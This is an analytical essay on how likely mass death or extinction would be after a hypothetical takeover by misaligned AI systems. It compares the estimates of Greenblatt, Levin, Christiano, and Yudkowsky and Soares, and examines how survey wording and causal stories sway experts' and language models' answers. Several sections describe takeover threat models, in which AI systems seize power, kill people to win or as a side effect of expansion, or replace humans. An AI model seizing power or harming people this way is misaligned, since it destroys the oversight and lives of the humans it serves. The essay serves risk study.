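For AI catastrophe, the available check is to compare people's direct estimates with the products of their estimates for each step. The two were close for the 42 forum readers. The superforecasters' direct answer was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the six premises. Good Judgment had even included a survey question that explained the worry about multiplying stages and asked whether their direct estimates differed from their products.

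Medians can produce a gap like this on their own, so the factor of five is weaker evidence than it looks that multiplying lowers the answer. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first says 10% and 90%, the second says 90% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But two of the three forecasters have a product of 9%, so the median of the products is 9%, even though all three multiplied correctly. Measuring how much of the superforecasters' gap is bias would require comparing each forecaster's direct answer with the product of that forecaster's own step estimates.

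## If AI systems took over, how likely would mass death or extinction be?

Published guesses of the chance that a successful AI takeover would cause human extinction range from one in four to near certainty. They all assume the takeover has already succeeded, so they exclude cases where humans regain control first. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise can't be used to estimate how many people would survive a takeover.

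The people who made these guesses all want to prevent a takeover, whether or not anyone would survive it. Their disagreement affects P(C|L) only if "catastrophe" means mass death or extinction, because any lasting takeover would count as a catastrophe if the term included permanent disempowerment.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guesses that if AI systems took over, about 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation, and that literal extinction would be about 25% likely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

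He defines "takeover" as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of every civilization that began on Earth. He excludes cases where some group of humans controls the AI systems, where the AI systems gained power through deals they mostly kept, or where digital copies of human minds hold much of the power.

Extinction means that, within 300 years of the takeover, every human is dead because of it. It doesn't count if people make an informed choice to stop existing. His definition of death is broader than the usual one. If an AI system rewired someone's brain without consent and turned them into a very different person, that would count as a death. So would "uploading" (scanning a brain and running it on a computer), unless the person agreed or would be fine with it on reflection.

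Whether an outcome counts as extinction can depend on these details. Suppose AI systems let everyone live out a natural life but allowed no more births. The last human would die well within 300 years, so this seems to be extinction under Greenblatt's definition, even though the AI systems killed nobody.

He considers three main ways that people could die:

- *The struggle for power.* Killing people might help AI systems to win or to keep what they have won, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. Weaker systems have more reason to kill, because they can't otherwise be confident of winning.
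- *Industrial expansion.* AI systems that build as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. People would die as a side effect.
- *Deliberate killing.* Humans feature heavily in training data, so AI systems could end up with specific preferences about them, and some of those preferences might be lethal. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because on reflection an AI system would probably want something less specific.

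| Cause (supposing takeover) | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Struggle for power, if expansion does not cause extinction | none given | 5% | 25% |
| Deliberate killing | 8% | 4% | none given |
| All causes | none given | about 25% | about 50% |

The extinction figures add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to roughly half of all people.

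Greenblatt based his estimate of deaths during the struggle for control partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that coup leaders, unlike AI systems, want people to rule over. He answered that governments living off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and that an AI system might do better by gaining power slowly than by risking the response a massacre could provoke. Another commenter suggested that an AI system could start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

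His estimates have changed over time. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill over 99% of people after a takeover, and a two in three chance that they would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again, giving a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. The 25% appears to cover only industrial expansion. If so, adding his other causes brings the chance of extinction back to about a third.

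### Why an AI might spare people

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if AI systems didn't care about human survival and had nothing to gain from it. But he guesses that moving humans into shelters would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For AI systems that plan to spread through space, this would mean losing well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough to prevent extinction, although the survivors might be living in shelters on a ruined planet.

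He thinks this wish could come from how humans trained the AI systems, which might leave them caring a little about people, or from someone else offering them something in return for keeping people alive. The offer could come from aliens whom the AI systems eventually meet, or through "acausal trade", in which two sides that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his hope that AI systems will have a reason to spare people to both kinds of trade combined. Much of that hope therefore depends on aliens and unusual decision theory, neither of which anyone can test.

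He puts the chance of at least a weak motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a weak motive fails at 20%. So the probability that a weak motive exists and works is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. He then makes small adjustments, mainly for AI systems that care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, to reach the table's 25% chance of many people dying.

A weak motive could fail for several reasons. The AI systems might be so impatient that a month's delay matters to them. They might be racing each other, so that whichever one stops to build shelters loses. Or they might never get around to building them, just as people often neglect minor priorities that would take little effort.

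The fact that a takeover has happened should also affect these probabilities. Very impatient AI systems have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans, so they are less likely to be in charge afterwards. One of Greenblatt's commenters made a similar point in the other direction, that if training had worked well enough to make AI systems care about people, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover.

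That commenter put the chance that AI systems would care even a little, with trade included, at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keeping his 20% raises the chance that weak motives fail to protect people from 32% to 90%. Most of the difference between Greenblatt's estimate and near-certain doom therefore comes from the estimate of whether AI systems would care at all.

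### Half of people dying and a half chance of extinction

An expected death toll of 50% is an average over many possible outcomes, whereas a 50% chance of extinction is the probability of one outcome. Two hypothetical cases can therefore have the same expected death toll but very different chances of extinction.

| Case (illustrative) | Outcomes after takeover | Expected share killed | Chance that most people die | Chance of extinction |
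|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even chances that 40% or 60% die | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | even chances that nobody or everybody dies | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 4 billion in both cases. But case B carries a 50% chance that nobody survives, whereas in case A at least 3.2 billion people always survive and could have descendants.

The expected share of humanity killed can't be lower than the chance of extinction, because extinction kills everyone, but it can be much higher. If the expected share is 50%, the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

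### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, argues that outcomes cluster at the extremes, as in case B. He puts the probability of extinction, or near-extinction in which a tiny fraction of people live on in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

These three figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover, so the 29% isn't comparable to Greenblatt's 25%. Supposing a takeover, Levin says, the expected fatalities are around 89%. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figures match if every takeover falls in the first two groups, everyone dies in the first, and half of people die on average in the second:

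(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 = 89%

If the average in the middle group were 1% instead of half, the expected toll would be 79%, and if it were 99%, the toll would be almost 100%. The calculation also leaves out any takeover that kills hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 points were such takeovers, the expected toll would drop to 33/47, or 70%. Levin's two clusters therefore describe the future as a whole, whereas nearly all the probability is at the deadly end once he supposes a takeover.

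He expects extremes for several reasons. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions later. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.

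Levin draws an analogy with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and very few kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions rationally. He says that when current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona, and that such a system might kill everyone even if that left it much worse off.

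The airliner analogy is a bit weak, because the passengers all share one impact while humanity is spread across a planet. Nuclear war, by Greenblatt's guess, is a disaster that would kill an intermediate share of people, though Levin could answer that the AI would then kill the survivors. The argument about resistance is better, but it assumes people can still fight when the expansion becomes dangerous. Greenblatt supposes that AI systems already hold effectively all the power by then, so most of the fighting would come earlier, in what he calls the struggle for power.

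### Christiano's figures

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published a set of guesses in 2023. He gave 22% to an AI takeover and 11% to most humans dying because of one. The second is part of the first, so dividing them gives the conditional:

0.11 / 0.22 = 50%

That agrees with what he wrote elsewhere the same year, that the chance of a takeover killing billions is more like 50% than 99%. The 11% covers the ten years after people build powerful AI, and the 22% has no time limit, but he expects almost all takeovers to happen within those ten years. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so this is not a probability of extinction. He said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

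Christiano has since said much more about whether a takeover will happen than about what would follow it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment, in which case "most people could die", but he gave no number for this.

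In November 2026 he did give numbers, in a public lecture. Constantin (2026) reports one in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as putting the chance of takeover at about a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

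None of these statements gives the probability of mass death if AI systems took over. The 20% and the 10% can't be combined to get it, because the 20% includes harm without a takeover. Dividing the 20% by the 10% would give 200%, which is impossible for a probability. These statements therefore don't revise the 50% from 2023.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online resources, on a page called *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They say the title doesn't claim complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

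Soares (2023) sets out the central argument for why an AI would kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* He assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and could use extra resources to pursue its goals. Such an AI could use the biosphere's energy as well as the sun's. Even if it left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with collectors. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, so killing them would be easier than guarding against them forever.

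Soares doesn't expect humans' ability to trade with an AI to protect them, because an AI that can rearrange atoms could use people's atoms to make better trading partners. Horses survived the invention of the car because some humans like them. An AI that liked humans might keep humans alive for the same reason, but Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

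Christiano gives the best published reply to this step, in a comment on the same post. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed people. So anyone making this argument needs to show that AI systems would have no such preference, which Soares had assumed.

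Christiano doesn't think this makes people safe. He thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is war between AI systems. AI systems as a group would gain almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but one side in a war could win by doing so. Sparing people therefore requires little sacrifice only when AI systems aren't fighting each other. He also thinks extinction is more likely to come from weak systems killing people to win, or from systems whose preferences happen to be incompatible with human life, than from pure indifference.

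Soares replied that he meant his post only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But he expects such an AI to replace people with a version it prefers, which he counts as killing them. He replied similarly to Greenblatt in 2025, adding that most ways of keeping copies of people to sell to aliens would involve a step most people would call death.

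### Where the authors part

| Source | Supposing takeover, an estimate of | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | the chance of extinction | 25%, perhaps a third after his update |
| Greenblatt | the expected share killed | 50% |
| Christiano | the chance that most people die | 50% (calculated) |
| Levin | the expected share killed | 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | the chance of extinction | close to certain, no percentage |

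Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano and Soares say much the same. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them that death is almost certain if it isn't.

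Much of the dispute between Greenblatt and his critics is about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. He imagines AI systems that would give up a billionth of what they have to keep people alive, however rich the systems become. One critic answered that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that made the same kind of choice about each galaxy could prefer that people live and still let them die. Greenblatt replied that even fairly utilitarian humans wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and he thinks AI systems could plausibly share that attitude. The critic thought human attitudes were a poor guide to how AI systems trained by trial and error would behave.

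They also disagree about whose idea of survival the AI systems would follow. Greenblatt expects an AI that wanted to help people, or that someone was paying to help them, to respect what those people want. Soares expects even a well-meaning AI to act on its own idea of what would be better for them. If an AI scanned everyone's brain and ran the copies in a pleasant simulation, Soares would probably call that extinction, while Greenblatt's answer would depend on whether the people had agreed to it or would accept it on reflection.

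The other main premise concerns how powerful the winning AI systems are and how many there are. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. Christiano takes such fights seriously, and Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. A very powerful AI can safely ignore humanity, while one that is only slightly ahead could still be threatened by missiles, sabotage and rival AI projects. One of Greenblatt's critics concluded that people are likely to survive only if a single AI pulls far ahead very fast, which the critic understood Greenblatt to consider one of the least plausible scenarios.

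## How much do survey answers depend on the wording of the question?

Greenblatt used several paragraphs to define a takeover before giving a numerical estimate of what would follow. A survey of thousands of busy researchers has room for only a sentence or two of description, so the researchers fill in the rest. Changing the wording can move the answers by a few percentage points or, in one experiment on the public, by a factor of nearly a million.

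AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave different participants different versions of the same question and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

### Three wordings of one question

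Each respondent got one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random. In the general wording, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The inability wording replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year wording added a deadline to the general one. AI Impacts had already used the general and inability wordings in 2022.

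| Wording | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Inability | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The deadline lowered the mean a little, as it should, because a catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time. But the wording about human inability to control AI got the higher number in both years, when it should have got the lower one.

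If humans fail to control advanced AI and go extinct because of it, then AI advances caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction without a loss of control, for example if a group used an AI system that followed its instructions to engineer a virus that wiped out humanity. The general wording therefore covers every future that the inability wording covers, plus others, so the inability wording should get a probability no higher than the general one.

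### Is the gap real?

In 2023 the two means differ by 3.2 percentage points. The preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives the standard deviations, which are 26 points for the inability wording and 23 for the general one. That is enough to calculate the standard error, a measure of how far the difference would typically stray through luck in who got which question:

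√(26²/661 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was in the same direction and larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few respondents that its standard error is 2.7 points, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But this doesn't explain the gap. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance, which the standard error already allows for. If every researcher would have obeyed the rule when given both questions, the inability group should have had the lower mean and median.

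Rounding explains why the medians differ by so much, at 5% for the general wording and 10% for the inability wording. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. The share giving at least 10% was just under half for the general wording and just over half for the inability wording, so a shift of about four respondents in a hundred was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Rounding explains the gap in the means much less well. Someone who thinks 6% for the general question and 4% for the narrower one would probably say 5% to both, which hides the difference without reversing it.

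Respondents may also have read "inability to control" very broadly. A researcher could think that any AI disaster, including one that terrorists start, shows that humans failed to control AI. The two questions would then mean the same thing and should get the same answer, so this reading doesn't explain why the inability wording would get a higher one.

For the number to be higher, people must have understood the questions more differently than this. Some may have taken the inability as given and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI. Others may have thought of better chatbots and medical tools when they read "AI advances", and of a disaster when they read "inability to control". The second possibility resembles psychology experiments on conjunctions, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The survey data can't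 distinguish between these explanations.

The wording effect is probably real but small. A shift of 3.2 points is about an eighth of the standard deviation of answers to the same question. Most of the disagreement among AI researchers about extinction would remain if they were all asked about it with the same wording.

### What the researchers were estimating

Both wordings ask for the probability that the cause occurs and produces the catastrophe, not for P(C|L). Getting P(C|L) from the 19.4% means dividing it by the probability of losing control, which the question didn't ask for. If the researchers put that probability at 25%, P(C|L) would be 78%, and if they put it at 60%, P(C|L) would be 32%.

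Some respondents may also have thought that being unable to control advanced AI is itself permanent disempowerment, which the question counts as a catastrophe. Their answers would then be estimates of P(L).

### Larger effects in the same survey

The same respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist and divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). On average, they gave the extremely bad outcome 9%. Their answers to the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment averaged almost 17% across the wordings.

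This gap, between answers from nearly the same people, is more than twice as large as the one between the inability and general wordings. The assumption that such machines exist should, if anything, have raised the 9%. The list of alternatives probably lowered it, since people had to divide their probability between good and bad outcomes. The order may also have mattered, because the direct questions came at the end of the survey, when some respondents had just spent several minutes on the dangers of AI.

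Answers about dates depended even more on the wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it's hard to see why occupations would take 69 years longer. Grace and her colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out that the two questions came with different instructions. In another comparison, some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. The median wait was 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second.

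*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects like these among the main limits of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues also write that if seemingly unimportant changes can shift the answers a lot, even the average of a large group isn't an accurate guide. They still think researchers' guesses are worth having, because researchers' knowledge of the technology makes them better placed than most people to guess.

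### The example-odds experiment

Most people have little practice with very small probabilities. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is absurdly unlikely may still write "1%" or "5%", because those feel like small numbers.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked college graduates for the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in different ways. Some of them first saw the odds of other low-probability events as examples. According to Grace and her colleagues, those people gave much lower estimates, and the answers to the different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. For scale, a millionth of 5% is 1 in 20 million.

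The experiment shows that the graduates had no stable number in mind, but not which of their answers was closer to the truth. The examples may well have taught people how to express a tiny chance, but they may also have led people to think the questioner expected one. A list of rare events is an anchor, and a list of common disasters might have raised the answers instead.

It is unclear whether the wording would sway AI researchers as easily. Grace and her colleagues suspect that researchers' knowledge and mathematical training would protect them somewhat. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave *higher* probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, although they presumably had more practice with small probabilities. This is fairly weak reassurance, because people who find AI frightening are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

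The problem should be less severe for P(C|L) than for the overall risk, because examples of rare events mostly affect people who are choosing between a small probability and a tiny one. Most published guesses about what follows a takeover are 25% or more. The problem could still matter for people who expect humanity to recover, such as the superforecasters whose answers to Carlsmith's premises implied a figure of 2%.

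### Who answers, and what changed by 2024

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have focused more on who replied than on the wording. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and people worried about AI might have been keener to do so. In *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that the median answer among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for everyone. This seems a good reply to the charge that activists produced the 5%, but it doesn't address the wording, which could have affected these people's answers too.

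When two surveys differ in both their wording and their respondents, comparing them doesn't show how much the wording affected the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an event at Harvard where the audience answered an adapted version of the general wording. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. But the organisers had added a remark about AI advances being "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about existential risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. The paper lists all of these as possible reasons for the difference, and the choice to attend was probably a large one.

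The same caution applies to changes over time. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces results from a December 2024 survey that appears to be the fourth AI Impacts survey, which ran that year. A quarter of the researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, when the general wording had a median of 5%, but these results can't establish that, because Hanania doesn't give the wording and the inability wording already had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The spread doesn't settle which question people were answering either, since the middle half of the new answers covers 24 points, compared with 19 for the general wording in 2023 and 29 for the inability wording.

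### What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's main catastrophe question is about deaths and doesn't use the word "disempowerment". The institute tells its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters that a global catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers from May and June 2026 under two assumptions about technology. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The medians without either assumption come from insider.gr's report on a *Bloomberg* article.

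| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' answers are at least in a sensible order, since the figures given without an assumption about progress fall between those for slow and rapid progress. The rapid-progress figures are conditional on capable AI, not on loss of control, so they are more comparable to the estimates that start from AGI than to P(C|L).

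Counting deaths makes the question clearer but changes what it covers. The question then includes a disaster that kills 15% of humanity, even if the survivors rebuild and stay in charge, but excludes a permanent takeover that kills no one. So the experts' 5% isn't directly comparable with the AI researchers' median of 5%.

Estimates depend heavily on how severe an outcome the question asks about. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, but a 2.13% chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity. The severity threshold can reverse which group looks more worried. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave this 62%, and the superforecasters 70%. The superforecasters seem to expect serious harm from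 AI but doubt that it would grow into a global catastrophe.

The panel members also disagreed about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any source. Assuming rapid progress, the median share was 67%. People with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with low shares considered the other dangers largely separate from AI. One participant, quoted by insider.gr, expected the most likely disasters on this scale to involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of a nuclear war in which generals use AI but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

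An earlier study by the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports their answers to a much broader question, about severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years. The worried group put this at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, though nobody had changed their mind. The sceptics doubted that a catastrophe would be early and total, and the narrower question made them look as if they thought AI was almost harmless.

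Readers can also misunderstand a question after everyone has answered it. In late 2025 the institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had instead asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario most closely matched the state of AI. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario and the rest a slower one would answer 23%, while giving rapid progress almost no chance of being the majority view. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*.

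### What safety leaders mean by disempowerment

In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures cover all causes. Most people who attend such a summit have also already decided that the risk is serious, so their average is a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

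Their comments are more useful on wording, because they show that people who work on this subject full time don't agree about what "disempowerment" means. One respondent wouldn't count a future without today's humans as disempowerment, as long as human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another meant a loss of control in which few or no human values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that share many of humanity's values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

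Two people with the same expectations about AI can give different answers if they read "disempowerment" differently. Suppose both give 8% to extinction, 10% to a future in which AI systems rule and human values are lost, and 12% to one in which AI systems rule but human values survive. The first person counts any permanent rule by AI as disempowerment and answers 30%, while the second counts it only if human values are lost and answers 18%.

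This ambiguity affects P(C|L) more than most other estimates. In the 12% of futures where AI systems rule and human values survive, both people would say that humans had lost control, but only the first would call the result a catastrophe. If the three kinds of future are the only ones in which humans lose control, P(C|L) is 100% for the first person and 18/30, or 60%, for the second.

### Asking the language models

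In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question in its general wording. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. At the default settings, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the human researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

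The models' agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If 241 people had all read the same few articles, they might also agree closely, but their answers wouldn't count as 241 separate pieces of evidence. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This might reflect better reasoning, but price is a rough measure of ability, and a model can also get better at repeating what it has read.

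He used only one English wording, so the study doesn't measure how much the models' answers depend on phrasing. A follow-up study could easily give them the inability wording too and see whether they make the same mistake as the researchers.

Kauk also asked the models to suppose that the catastrophe had happened and to choose its most likely primary cause. The four options were rogue AI (which he describes as loss of control over AI), competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, failures inside organisations, and malicious use. The models chose rogue AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%, and almost never chose the other two.

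This question is about P(L|C), the chance that loss of control was behind a catastrophe, so the 88% doesn't measure the chance that loss of control leads to catastrophe. It doesn't measure P(L|C) either, because each model named only its top choice. If every model gave rogue AI a 31% chance of being the main cause and each of the other three options 23%, they would all choose rogue AI, and it would get 100% of the answers.

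The answer options also left out "other", so a model had to pick one of the four even if it would otherwise have named a different cause or said it didn't know. The options overlap too. The description of competitive pressure includes people ceding control to AI systems, which fits many definitions of loss of control, so some of the 10% may belong with the 88%.

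## Does a detailed causal story raise the estimate?

The inability wording in the AI Impacts survey added only a few words about how AI might cause a catastrophe, but a published scenario can add thousands. AI 2027 is probably the best-known example. As *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) summarises it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI system to automate coding, uses it to develop a better one, and sets off a rapid advance that ends in human extinction. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling the scenario "scary and vivid".

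Adding a step makes a story like this more coherent, because it explains how one event leads to another. It also makes the whole story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. Suppose humans have lost control of AI, and a forecaster considers these outcomes:

| What follows loss of control (illustrative) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Over a billion people die | 30% |
| Over a billion people die in a pandemic | 12% |
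| Over a billion people die in a pandemic from a virus that AI systems designed | 8% |
| The same, after the AI systems tricked a commercial laboratory into making the virus | 2% |

The probabilities can only fall from one row to the next. But someone who saw only the last row might well give it more than 2%, and someone who saw only the first might give it less than 30% because they didn't think of a particular way for a billion people to die.

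Multiplying the probabilities of a threat model's steps may therefore make an estimate too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, while reading the steps as a story may make it too high.

### The invasion of Poland

The best evidence that stories affect professional forecasters is still an experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In July 1982 the psychologists recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the US and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

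The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood. Each person saw only one version of a question, and everyone chose from the same nine answers, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The averages are geometric means.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
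| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, even though relations could have broken down in many other ways. The effect was smaller for the oil question. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because a huge fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

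Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy: judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The famous example is Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that in one version, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Linda is described in a way that suggests a feminist, so adding feminism makes the sentence fit her better.

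In the Poland question, a causal link also raises the estimate. In a separate, more direct test, students judged whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer was chosen 58% of the time, but only 29% of the time when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men.

Not every added cause raises the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause tends to do so when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing people would think of. One question described a smuggler under police investigation. Only 23% of students thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the question said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% thought so.

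If the same conditions hold for AI, a takeover story should affect newcomers' estimates more than specialists', because specialists have usually thought of the obvious routes already.

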